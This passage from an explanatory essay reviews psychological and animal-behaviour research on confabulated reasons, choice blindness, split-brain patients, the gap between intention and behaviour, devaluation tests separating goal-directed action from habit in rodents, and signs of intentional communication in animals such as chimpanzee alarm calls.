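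Nisbett and Wilson chose most of their situations because they expected people to give wrong reasons for their behaviour, so their results can't be used to estimate how often people are wrong in ordinary life.

### What an outsider would have guessed

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that we explain a choice by judging what would be likely to cause such a choice, using ideas we share with other people, rather than by remembering how we made it. Researchers can test this by giving outsiders only a short description of the situation and asking them to guess what would influence someone in it. If people who were in the situation have direct knowledge of their reasons, their reports should be more accurate than the outsiders' guesses.

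Nisbett carried out this test with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The file varied in whether it said she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilt coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her. Each reader judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, and then said how each detail had affected each judgement. Observers, who never saw a file, answered general questions, such as how much more they would like someone if they knew she was attractive. The experimenters measured the true effect of each detail by comparing the judgements of readers who had been given it with those of readers who had not.

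The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

| Judgement | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses | Readers' reports compared with true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers correctly identified what had affected their judgements of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as good, with a correlation of 0.98. Most people know that a strong academic record makes someone seem intelligent, so a reader could name this influence without looking into her own mind. Her report would be faithful, meaning that it correctly named what had influenced her, but it might not be grounded, which would require that the influence itself, or her awareness of it, produced the report. Nisbett and Wilson therefore argue that an accurate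 report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

The other three judgements are better evidence for a shared theory. Two people who both know the truth will agree, but when readers and observers make the same mistakes, something else must explain their agreement. Common beliefs about what makes a person likeable would explain it.

However, each correlation compares averages for only five details, and averages hide differences between people. If the spilt coffee made one reader like the applicant more and another like her less, and both said so correctly, their reports would cancel out, as would the effects. Each reader also saw only one version of the file, so nobody could measure how the coffee had affected any individual reader. The experiment tests whether people know what influences readers in general, and is much less able to detect what someone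 knows only about herself.

Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected that the similarity between observers and participants is a confounded test of access. They also argued that an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues from which participants work out what an experimenter expects of them, undermines Nisbett and Wilson's data. In the stocking interviews, for example, a shopper might suspect that position had influenced her but deny it because it sounds silly, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. Her denial would then be insincere, and so not confabulation.

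*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to sceptics about introspection, argues that they confuse a mental process with its psychological causes. On this view, a shopper could learn about her deciding through introspection without learning what caused her to decide as she did. The paper also argues that sceptics mistake reasoning and looking back for introspection. A shopper asked afterwards why she chose a particular pair may be reasoning or looking back, so a wrong answer would not show that her introspection had failed.

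This defends introspection better than it defends the answers people give. Someone who asks for a reason usually wants to know what led to the choice, and learning that the shopper was aware of choosing helps little with that. But the distinction does expose a gap in the usual reading of the experiment. Suppose the stockings looked sheerer to her because they came last in the row, and she chose them because they looked sheerer. Then "they were the sheerest" is false about the stockings, which were identical, but it names the consideration that led her to choose them. The results do not show whether this happened or whether she thought of sheerness only when the interviewer asked.

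Nisbett and Wilson allow that people know more about their own plans than observers do, and that a person may know whether he was pursuing a particular intention. The shopper knew she was trying to pick the best pair, much as Anscombe held that people know what they are doing without observing themselves. If she was mistaken, it was about why that pair seemed best.

### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

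To show that a particular person's explanation is false, experimenters need a case in which it could not be true. Johansson, Hall and colleagues created one with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces and asked the participant which was more attractive. Each photograph had a copy of the other hidden behind it. After the participant pointed to one, the experimenter laid the pictures face down and slid the hidden card across, covering the original with his sleeve. The participant picked up the face she had rejected and explained why she had chosen it.

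Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs, three of them with a swap. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once, and at most 26% when swaps they mentioned in an interview afterwards are included. They noticed more swaps when they could look for as long as they wanted, but not when the two faces were less alike. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a doctoral thesis from Lund University, reports similar results for the taste and smell of consumer goods, where people detected no more than a third of the swaps.

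Some explanations mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had. For example, a participant who had chosen a blonde might say she chose the woman for her dark hair. Other explanations fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped-in photograph looked solemn. Many were too general to assign to either face. Raters who did not know which trials involved a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real and swapped choices.

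Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people might also be confabulating when they explain their real choices. The similarity between these explanations and the ones people give for choices they did not make does not establish this, since a confabulated explanation can look just like a true one. But it does mean we cannot pick out the true explanations by how confident or detailed they are.

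All this assumes that people who didn't report a swap hadn't noticed it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested that assumption with a computer version of the task. They measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and afterwards asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30. In one experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and saw eight swaps each. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time. They later identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported, and wrongly picked out about 3% of the unswapped pairs. Their pupils had also widened more on the unreported swaps than on trials without a swap.

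Ten participants never mentioned a swap while explaining their choices. Nine of them said afterwards that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. One participant was visibly surprised by the first two swaps but then justified them. These people were not confabulating, because they knew they had not made the choice they were explaining.

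The second experiment used black-and-white faces, as the original study had, and found weaker evidence for hidden detection. The 23 participants reported 60% of swaps at the time and later identified only 29% of the rest. The memory test probably missed some swaps they had noticed, because they also failed to pick out nearly half of those they had pointed out aloud. If they remembered silent detections as well as reported ones, they would have noticed roughly half of the unreported swaps, after allowing for the 9% of unswapped pairs they wrongly picked. Their pupils widened even on swaps they neither reported nor later identified. They may have noticed these swaps and forgotten them, but a brain can also register a mismatch without the person being aware of it.

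Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to experiments with card tricks. A participant who sees the wrong picture on a screen can blame the computer, but one who has just been handed a card may doubt her own memory or hesitate to accuse the experimenter of cheating. The original 13% is therefore a poor measure of how often people fail to notice, though some of the participants who said nothing probably did not notice.

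Forgetting does not seem to be the whole explanation either. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic they found 20 faces, from 1 to 10. They then secretly changed three of each person's ratings by three points. People objected to 107 of the 264 changes. After learning that some ratings had been altered, they tried to recall the originals. They gave the altered number less than 3% of the time and came within one point of their own rating 85% of the time. Those who had missed a change did not recall reliably worse than those who had caught it. People may have rated the faces again instead of remembering their ratings, but either way, accepting a false rating had seldom replaced their own opinion.

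A fluent set of reasons is weak evidence of an intention, whether the speaker is confabulating or politely going along with a mistake, but the two problems have different remedies. Telling a participant that errors happen and that she should point them out helps if she is only being polite, but would not help if she sincerely believes that she chose the face in the photo she is holding.

### Split-brain patients

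Some of the most striking confabulations come from people whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) explains how researchers test these patients. What a person sees to the left of centre goes to the right hemisphere, and what they see to the right goes to the left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people. Researchers can send a picture to only one hemisphere by flashing it on one side for about a quarter of a second, before the eyes can move.

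*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (Marinsek, Turner and colleagues, 2014) describes the best-known case. Researchers showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, pointed to a shovel. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed".

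In a similar test, researchers flashed the words "stand up" to the right hemisphere of a patient who could read with both hemispheres but speak only with the left. He stood up. When they asked him why, he said he needed to stretch, according to LeDoux and colleagues. Marinsek and colleagues report that a patient told to stand claimed to be thirsty and to want a drink. Neither answer mentions the instruction the researchers had given.

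These cases are close to an ideal test of confabulation because the researchers know what caused the act and have good grounds to think the part of the brain producing the explanation did not receive that information. The patient still readily gives an ordinary reason that a listener would have no cause to doubt.

It is less clear how much split-brain experiments tell us about other people. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, point out that decades of research have relied on a small group of patients, who differ from one another, including in how many connections their surgeons cut. The separation is also incomplete. Patients can report, in words or with either hand, that something has appeared on either side of their vision, and where it is. Information may travel through deeper parts of the brain that surgery leaves intact, and the hemispheres may also influence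 each other through small movements of the eyes or face. When patients in early studies said they had seen nothing, they may have meant that they could not identify or name what they saw.

The chicken-shed story would be false even with some leakage of this kind. If the patient had known about the snow, he would have had a much better explanation for the shovel. But his brain may also have lacked a check that other people have. Marinsek and colleagues argue from several kinds of evidence that the left hemisphere tends to produce explanations and the right tends to detect conflicts and reject bad explanations. If they are right, cutting the connection between the hemispheres would make confabulation more common. Split-brain patients therefore show that a person can fluently explain an act without access to its cause, but we can't reliably infer from them how often other people do this.

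### When people do know why they chose

Experiments that use hidden influences reveal little about choices in which people can see the important considerations. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied such choices, like which home to rent or film to watch, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In five studies, participants chose between options that differed in several respects and then reported how they thought they had chosen. The researchers fitted computational models to each person's choices and compared the process they inferred with the person's own account.

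A simple model illustrates the idea. Suppose that a woman is choosing between flats, and that the value she places on each flat is

V = w₁ × (low rent) + w₂ × (floor space) + w₃ × (short commute)

where each w is the weight that she gives to that feature. One choice reveals little, because many sets of weights could lead to it. But if she repeatedly gives up floor space for a shorter commute, and seldom gives up a shorter commute for floor space, w₃ must be large compared with w₂. We can then check this against her report that the commute mattered most. People may also use other strategies, such as ignoring everything except the rent, so Morris and colleagues designed their method to allow for different ways of choosing.

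Participants varied a good deal, but they were often highly accurate, and more accurate than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Morris and colleagues also made the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had called for, and found that participants did better than informed observers. In the study of job applicants, the observers had matched the readers, but here the people who made the choices knew something that the observers did not.

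Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks. Nisbett and Wilson also expected people to be accurate when an influence is easy to notice and seems a plausible cause, and few other plausible causes are present. Rent and floor space are easy to notice and are obvious reasons for choosing a flat, but a stocking's position in a row is not an obvious reason for choosing it. Morris and colleagues also measured each person separately, so they could detect knowledge that the averages in the earlier study would have hidden.

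The advantage over observers is harder for Nisbett and Wilson to explain, but they have a possible answer. They accepted that people sometimes know about their own unusual reactions, so a woman who has always hated commuting could correctly report how much it affected her choices from that knowledge alone. She could also remember which flats she had just chosen and infer its influence from them. Comparing her with observers rules out this inference as the explanation only to the extent that the observers also know her choices. The results are therefore good evidence that people know things about their own choices that others do not, but they leave open whether people learn these things by observing the process as it happens.

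Training can also make reports accurate. In studies of clinical psychologists making diagnoses and stockbrokers assessing shares, Nisbett and Wilson found some agreement between the weight people said they gave each factor and the weight they actually gave it. They attribute this agreement to rules the professionals had learned and could have recited before seeing any cases. Delay should make reports worse, since people may forget what influenced them and give a conventional explanation instead.

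People also seem more likely to detect a swap when their preference is strong. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, participants were more likely to report a swap when they had been confident in their choice. Grassi and colleagues also cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of swaps. The experimental paper *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* links confabulation to choices that had little basis. Its title also suggests that a speaker's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether their explanation is true.

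By these standards, disputes about motive are among the hardest cases for self-report. The man who took his neighbour's ladder has a respectable explanation, that he was protecting the children, and he would find it plausible whether or not it was why he took the ladder. The nephew who visited his aunt because he wanted her house also really wanted to comfort her. If he says he went to comfort her, he is naming a reason that he had and that usually leads people to visit sick relatives. An observer would probably have guessed the same reason, so his saying it adds little evidence that he acted on it.

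### Meaning to do something and not doing it

Reports about future acts raise a different problem. A woman says she intends to start running three times a week, and a month later she has not run once. She may have said it only to please her doctor, or she may have meant it and failed to carry it out, like the shopper who bought margarine instead of butter.

People often fail to act on their intentions. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experimental tests that randomly assigned people either to a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something or to a comparison group. On average, the treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ, but changed behaviour by only 0.36. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average treated person exceeded about 75% of the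 comparison group in intention but only about 64% in behaviour.

Because the researchers assigned people at random, these results are better evidence that intentions affect behaviour than a correlation would be. They are not conclusive, since a treatment that strengthens an intention may also change behaviour in other ways, for example by teaching a skill. Webb and Sheeran found that intentions had less effect when people had little control over the behaviour and when circumstances favoured habit, where a situation triggers a behaviour regardless of how much the person now values its outcome. For example, a smoker who sincerely intends to stop may still light a cigarette when coffee is served.

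The gap between the change in intention (0.66) and the change in behaviour (0.36) does not measure insincerity, and it does not measure weakness of will either, because researchers usually learn about people's intentions by asking them. Some participants may have reported stronger intentions because they had just heard a lecture on the benefits of exercise and knew what the researchers wanted to hear. If so, part of the change in "intention" was only a change in what people said, and we should not expect their behaviour to follow it. We cannot work out how large that part was from the overall figures.

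In a single case, we can look for the signs of commitment that Bratman described. If the woman bought running shoes, turned down a standing invitation for Tuesday evenings and set an alarm, she probably meant what she said, even if she slept through the alarm. We can also remove an obstacle, such as by offering to look after her children if she blames the lack of childcare. If she intended to run, she then has a reason to go, or at least to explain what else is stopping her. If she turns the offer down and never mentions running again, it becomes more likely that she never intended to go, although she may have meant it at first and then changed her mind.

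## Tests of whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome

A hungry rat that presses a lever and eats the pellet that drops out may be pressing in order to get the pellet, or the sight of the lever may simply trigger a press because food followed presses in the past. Watching the rat press more under the same conditions can't distinguish these explanations, so psychologists change how much the rat wants the pellet, or whether pressing produces it, and see whether the rat presses less.

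### Belief and desire

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Heyes and Dickinson proposed that we should explain an animal's act by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the two combined rationally to produce it. The animal must act because it believes the act causes a certain result (the belief criterion) and because it wants that result (the desire criterion). They defended this standard in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995).

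Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it depends both on the animal's knowledge of what the action brings about and on how much the animal now values that outcome. With a habit, the situation triggers the behaviour, so a rat that started pressing a lever because it was hungry for pellets may still be pressing long after it stopped wanting them.

*Actions and Habits* (Dickinson and Pérez, 2018) explains how experiments can test each criterion. Changing the value of the outcome tests for desire. To establish belief, researchers must also show that this change affects behaviour through the connection between the act and the outcome.

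### Making the food worth less

The test for desire is called outcome devaluation. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the usual procedure. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, in sessions that involve no pressing, the experimenter gives it pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride. The injection makes the rat sick, and it comes to dislike the pellets. Control rats get the same pellets and injections on separate days, so they feel just as sick but don't connect the sickness with the food. Finally, both groups can press the lever, which no longer produces anything. If the rats that dislike pellets press less than the control rats, their pressing depended on wanting the pellets.

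The experimenter has to leave out the food in the final test. If pressing still produced pellets, a rat could press, taste something disgusting and gradually stop, which would show only that it learns from unpleasant experiences. Without food, the rat never experiences a press followed by a disgusting pellet, so to press less it has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are disgusting. Animals also stop pressing when no food comes, so researchers keep the test short and give the same test to animals that still want the food for comparison.

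Researchers can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre, 2013) describes a version with two actions. A rat learns to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution, or the other way round. After the rat has eaten as much as it wants of one food, the experimenter offers the lever and the chain together, without rewards. The rat tends to do less of the action that used to produce that food. A general loss of appetite would not explain this preference for one action over the other.

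A simple index summarises the result:

Devaluation index = (valued presses − devalued presses) / (valued presses + devalued presses)

Suppose a goal-directed mouse makes 90 presses in a test when it still wants the food and 30 when it has eaten its fill. Its index is (90 − 30) / (90 + 30) = 0.5. A habitual mouse might make 62 and 58 presses, which gives 4 / 120, or about 0.03. An index of 1 means the animal made no presses when the food was devalued, and 0 means devaluation made no difference. Some researchers instead divide the devalued presses by the total, which gives 0.25 for the first mouse and 0.48 for the second. A pure habit scores 0.5 on that scale, so a score of 0.5 can indicate goal-directed behaviour in one paper and habit in another.

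The index does not measure how much an animal pressed, since 3 presses against 1 also gives 0.5. Dickinson and Pérez think that a goal-directed system and a habit system operate side by side and that their effects add up. If so, both could contribute to the same burst of pressing, and an intermediate score need not mean that the animal is halfway between two states.

A low score can also come from confusion about which act produces which food. In *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* (2022), Ma, Huang and colleagues trained 24 rats to press two levers for two foods. Some had been drinking alcohol for eight weeks and the others only water. Both groups pressed less for a devalued food. The researchers then swapped the foods the levers produced, retrained the rats and repeated the test. The water group still favoured the lever for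 the food they wanted, while the alcohol group pressed both about equally. Ma and colleagues interpret the alcohol group's behaviour as more like habit. But a rat that had only half learned the new arrangement might also press both levers, even if every press was an attempt to get the food it wanted.

### Making the act useless

To test for belief, researchers can change whether the act affects getting the food while leaving the food as attractive as before. In this procedure, called contingency degradation, Mannella and colleagues explain that the animal first learns to press for food, and the experimenter then delivers the same food whether or not the animal presses. This procedure is close to the counterfactual test of whether an agent would still act if the result were going to happen anyway.

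Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of getting a pellet in any second in which it presses a lever, and no chance otherwise. The experimenter then adds free pellets, with a 5% chance in every second without a press. The pellets taste as good as before, but pressing no longer makes them more likely. If the rat can also pull a chain for sugar solution, and the experimenter gives none of it for free, the chain is still worth pulling.

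The same kind of index works here, with the useful act replacing the valued one. If a goal-directed rat that used to do both equally now pulls the chain 80 times and presses the lever 20 times, its index is (80 − 20) / 100 = 0.6. A habitual rat might pull 52 times and press 48 times, for an index of 0.04. Free pellets can also make a rat tired of pellets, which would reduce its pressing for a different reason, so it helps to test the rat again once it is hungry.

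Researchers need this second test because some behaviour is sensitive to the value of food even though the animal need not know what the behaviour achieves. If a light regularly comes on before food arrives, a pigeon will start to peck the light, although pecking does nothing. This is Pavlovian learning, in which an animal learns that one event signals another. Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, note that such learning tends to respond directly to changes in the value of the reward, but generally not to changes in what the animal's acts produce. A pigeon might therefore peck less after its food lost value, and seem to satisfy the desire criterion, without believing that pecking produces food.

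Heyes and Dickinson describe an omission schedule, in which pecking a light cancels the food that would otherwise follow it. Their pigeon pecked the light, lost the food every time and eventually stopped. Food then followed the light again, so the pigeon resumed pecking and lost the food again. This cycle occurred twice in 40 trials, and they say that such cycles can often continue indefinitely.

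The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff suggested that an animal on such a schedule might still believe that its behaviour works. In one experiment, chicks kept approaching a food bowl although they would have done better to stay away. They still got food about 30% of the time, which might be enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this does not fit the pigeon's cycle, in which it resumed pecking after a run of trials where it had not pecked and had received food every time. If it had been reasoning about the effects of pecking, it should have learned from those trials not to peck.

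### From action to habit

Lever pressing that begins as a goal-directed action can become a habit. In an experiment published in 1982, the psychologist Christopher Adams let some rats earn 100 rewards by pressing a lever and others earn 500, then devalued the food. In a later test without rewards, the rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less than rats that still wanted the food, while those that had earned 500 pressed just as much. Smith and Graybiel describe this persistence as a defining mark of habit.

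Practice does not always have this effect. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla reported in 1985 that rats could remain sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. How the animal earns its reward also matters. On a ratio schedule, the reward depends on the number of presses, so pressing twice as fast brings twice as much food. On an interval schedule, a reward becomes available after some time and the next press collects it, so pressing faster brings little extra food. Smith and Graybiel note that variable-interval schedules, in which the wait varies unpredictably, can produce habits even without extended training.

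Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, kept the schedule the same and varied only the amount of training. They held each mouse's head still so that researchers can later follow individual brain cells as a habit forms. In the main comparison, of 27 mice, every press at first earned a little chocolate- or vanilla-flavoured drink. Once a mouse had pressed 50 times in a session on two days running, it spent one day on a variable-interval schedule with an average wait of 15 seconds. The average wait then rose to 30 seconds, for two days in one group and seven in the other, with a one-hour session each day.

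Before each devaluation test, a mouse could drink freely for 45 minutes. On one test day it got the flavour it had worked for, and on another the other flavour, to control for general fullness. It then had ten minutes with the lever, during which pressing earned no reward. The mice with two days of training pressed significantly less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for. Those with seven days showed no significant difference, and a direct comparison confirmed that devaluation had affected the two groups differently.

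Manusky and colleagues then used an omission schedule with 26 of the mice. The drink arrived every 20 seconds if a mouse left the lever alone, but any press restarted the wait. The group with more training pressed more, so it received fewer drinks. It also pressed more in a ten-minute unrewarded test the next day.

The mice trained on the schedule for two days and those trained for seven were separate groups, so the researchers did not observe the same mouse's press changing from a goal-directed action to a habit. But the groups had learned to press in the same way and performed similarly at first, so the five extra days are the most likely reason that the same movement, on the same lever and for the same drink, was goal-directed in the first group and habitual in the second.

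In a further comparison of 39 mice, the researchers used a drug to quieten the dorsolateral striatum, a deep brain region that earlier studies had linked to habits. All the mice received the drug, but it could quieten the region only in those given a particular receptor. With the region quietened, mice with seven days of training again pressed less for a drink they had already had their fill of, and pressed less when pressing delayed the drink. This suggests that the mice still knew what pressing produced after the extra training, but that this knowledge had stopped controlling their pressing.

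Bouton reviews experiments in which moving an animal to a different place or giving it unexpected rewards also restored goal-directed control. Uncertainty can prevent a habit from forming. In one experiment, rats could earn food only while a 30-second tone was playing, and only about half of the tones led to food. These rats were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, although simpler procedures can produce a habit after about 360. Other rats that could earn food during every tone did develop a habit.

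Bouton suggests that animals pay less attention to their actions once the reward becomes predictable. The evidence is mixed, because when the signal was the lever sliding into the box, rats developed a habit even if only half the signals led to food. Either way, how often an animal has done something is a poor guide to whether it still does it for the result.

### When devaluation fails

An animal that keeps pressing after devaluation may have a habit, or it may still want the food. In an example from Heyes and Dickinson, a rat learns to work for sugar solution while hungry, and an experimenter then makes it thirsty. We might expect thirst to change how much the rat wants the solution, but unchanged behaviour would not show that it isn't acting for the sake of the drink, because it may not know what the solution is worth to it when it is thirsty. Earlier experiments had shown that rats adjust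 in this situation only if they have already had a chance to consume the solution and food pellets while thirsty.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that a similar problem has misled researchers who study people. In earlier studies, participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, ate one of them until they were full, and then had another chance to press. Two research teams found that most participants did not press less for the snack they had eaten, even after a single day of training, and concluded that the task quickly creates habits. But someone who is full may want the snack for later, or may think that collecting more counts as doing well in the experiment. Such a person is pressing for a reason that eating the snack did not remove.

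Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. They had 107 students press keys to earn pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each of which increased their pay. Some students trained for one day and others for three. The researchers then told them that one of the two outcomes would now reduce their pay, asked how pleasant they found each, and tested them without rewards. Students pressed much less for the outcome that would reduce their pay, and how much they cut back did not differ significantly with the amount of training.

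The researchers predicted that all the students would fall into one goal-directed group. A statistical analysis instead divided them into 71 who adjusted strongly and 36 who adjusted less, though most of the 36 also adjusted somewhat. The first group included 56% of the students with one day of training and 77% of those with three, whereas we would expect the percentage to fall with more training if practice had been building a habit.

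Students in the less responsive group also rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant than the others did. Across all the students, those for whom devaluation had worked better, judged by these ratings, tended to change their pressing more, with a correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found similar correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 when they reanalysed the data from the two snack studies. So failed devaluation probably accounts for some of the apparent habits, but the correlations are too weak to show that it accounts for all of them. Replacing snacks with money also changed the method of devaluation as well as its strength, because the students had to understand an announcement instead of feeling full.

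Researchers can test whether a mouse still wants a drink by seeing whether it chooses it over another. Manusky and colleagues gave one flavour for 90 minutes to eight mice that were not in the main experiment, then offered them both flavours, and the mice drank more of the other one. The mice in the main experiment had only 45 minutes, but that was long enough to change how the mice with less training pressed, and the mice with more training had drunk a similar amount. The mice with more training also did worse on the omission schedule, where the researchers had not tried to make the drink less attractive. Weak devaluation is therefore unlikely to explain why they kept pressing.

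### A belief or only a learned link

If a rat passes both tests, its pressing depends on what pressing produces and on whether the rat wants that outcome. Heyes and Dickinson think this kind of evidence justifies explaining the press by a belief and a desire. They call such explanations "intentional" in the broad philosophical sense that beliefs and desires are about something, so they are not claiming that the rat has made a plan.

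Mannella and colleagues offer a more modest explanation, in which goal-directed behaviour depends on two learned associations, one between an action and its outcome and one between the outcome and its current value. On their account, when the idea of a valued food becomes active in the brain, it prompts the action that leads to that food. If the food loses its value, or the action no longer affects whether the food arrives, the relevant association changes and the rat presses the lever less. Such a rat would pass both tests without doing anything we would normally call reasoning.

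Dickinson and Pérez describe the process as practical inference, or working out what to do from what one wants and what one believes will bring it about. But in their computer simulation, the "belief" depends on how closely the rate of pressing and the rate of reward have risen and fallen together. It is hard to see how the two standard tests could distinguish that kind of belief from a learned association. The tests rule out the possibility that the lever merely triggers the press, which is a substantial result, but they don't show how much thought the press involves.

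*GOALIATH*, which presents a theory of goal-directed behaviour, suggests that the criteria of belief and desire may involve more theory than we need to define a goal. Hurley (2003), in *Animal Action in the Space of Reasons*, argues by contrast that an animal can have reasons without full conceptual abilities. A reason can be tied to one context, so an animal might act on it there but be unable to use the same knowledge elsewhere. If Hurley is right, a rat that fails to apply what it knows about levers to a new problem could still have had a reason for pressing them.

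Allen and Bekoff doubted that such tests could settle the matter. No experiment tests a belief in isolation, because we can always keep the hypothesis that the animal has the belief by supposing that it wanted or knew something else. They also thought that the tests were designed with too little regard for how a species evolved and lives, and that a response could be a sign of a mental state even if it failed them. For example, a predator's "search image" of its prey might be about the prey without leading to behaviour that passes Heyes and Dickinson's tests.

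Heyes and Dickinson agree that no single experiment is decisive, and that researchers may fail to change the right belief or desire. But they note that people readily explain even a sunflower's turning towards the sun by what it wants, so researchers need to say what evidence would count against such an explanation. Evolution can make behaviour suit an animal's usual surroundings without the animal understanding anything. Researchers can test for this by putting the animal in a situation where the usual connections no longer hold, as the omission schedule did for the pigeon. Artificial tests are useful for this reason, although failing one is weaker evidence if the animal has never faced anything like it.

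Even if the rat has a belief and a desire, it may not have an intention in the sense of a commitment. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, from a course on philosophy and behavioural science, notes that philosophers usually say intentions connect actions to their goals, and asks whether something else could. The process Dickinson describes is a candidate. A rat that reconsidered at every moment whether it wanted a pellet, and pressed the lever whenever it did, would do very well on both tests without ever committing to a course of action.

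To test for commitment, an experimenter could impose a delay between an animal's choice and the chance to act on it. A committed animal might prepare during the delay, pass up a slightly better offer, and return to its task after an interruption. A strong habit could also survive these distractions, so the experimenter would need to devalue the outcome in some trials. If the animal stuck to its choice through the distractions but dropped it once the outcome was worthless, its behaviour would be hard to explain as either a habit or a fresh decision at each moment.

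## Evidence that animals intend to communicate

Signals are the nearest thing most animals have to a report, so it matters whether animals direct them at anyone. *Inferential Communication* (Warren and Call, 2022) gives the example of a young chimpanzee that reaches towards its mother's back to get a ride. Unlike a rat pressing a lever, which acts directly on the lever, the chimpanzee depends on its mother noticing the gesture and responding. It may be reaching in order to make her carry it, or discomfort may trigger the movement and mothers may have learned how to respond.

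### Three orders of communicative intention

Researchers usually classify communicative intentions with a scheme from Daniel Dennett. *Investigating intentionality in elephant gestural communication* (Eleuteri, Bates and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with hot coals. Someone who picks one up and yelps in pain has a zero-order communicative intention, which means no intention to communicate. Someone who shouts "stop there" at a friend walking towards the coals has a first-order intention, to change what the friend does. Someone who tells the friend that the coals are still hot has a second-order intention, to change what the friend knows or believes.

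All three sounds might keep the friend away from the coals, so we can't tell the order of an intention from its effect on the listener. The philosopher Paul Grice held that true communication requires at least a second-order intention. Biologists generally ask first whether an animal has first-order intentions, and by "intention" they usually mean something closer to a goal than to Bratman's settled commitment.

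### Signs borrowed from the study of infants

Infants gesture before they can say what they want. In the 1970s developmental psychologists listed behaviours that would distinguish a deliberate gesture from a reflex, and primatologists later applied the list to apes. Each behaviour on the list also has a simpler explanation than intent.

| Sign | What the animal does | What else could explain it |
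|---|---|---|
| Audience | Signals when another animal is present, but seldom when alone | Company excites it |
| Checking attention | Looks at the other animal first, and uses touch or sound if the other is not looking | It has learned that gestures pay off when a face is visible |
| Waiting | Pauses after signalling | It has learned that food tends to follow a pause |
| Persistence | Signals again if nothing happens | Whatever excited it is still there |
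| Elaboration | Tries a different signal after a failure | Frustration makes its behaviour more varied |
| Stopping | Stops once it has what it seemed to want | Getting the food has calmed it |

*Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality* (Schel, Townsend and colleagues, 2013) therefore recommends looking for several signs together. This helps only if the signs don't share a simpler explanation. Some male birds display to a female who is watching and continue until she mates or leaves, which seems to satisfy the tests for an audience and for persistence. But as Eleuteri and colleagues point out, the female's presence could arouse the male, and his arousal could explain why he keeps displaying.

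Warren and Call argue that no combination of these signs proves an intention, and that a stronger test is whether the signalling still works when circumstances change. For example, some coral reef fish use a gesture to show a hunting partner where prey is, but nobody knows whether they could adapt it if the usual conditions changed.

### A python beside the path

Many researchers regarded ape gestures as deliberate but ape calls as outbursts of emotion. Schel and colleagues tested this with wild chimpanzees in Uganda's Budongo Forest. They made a model python from a real python's skin, hid it under leaves beside a trail and pulled it about 20 centimetres with fishing line when a chosen chimpanzee came within two metres. Seven chimpanzees met the snake three times, once alone and twice in company, and six others met it once. The chimpanzees made 1,273 calls: 876 quiet "soft huus", 229 louder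 "alarm huus" and 168 loud, abrupt "waa barks".

The soft huus looked like expressions of fear. Five of the seven chimpanzees made them within about eight seconds of seeing the snake when alone, and six did so in company. The louder calls usually came later, on average about a minute after the snake appeared. By then, in some trials that began with one chimpanzee alone, others had called or arrived. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether chimpanzees make the louder calls only when they have an audience.

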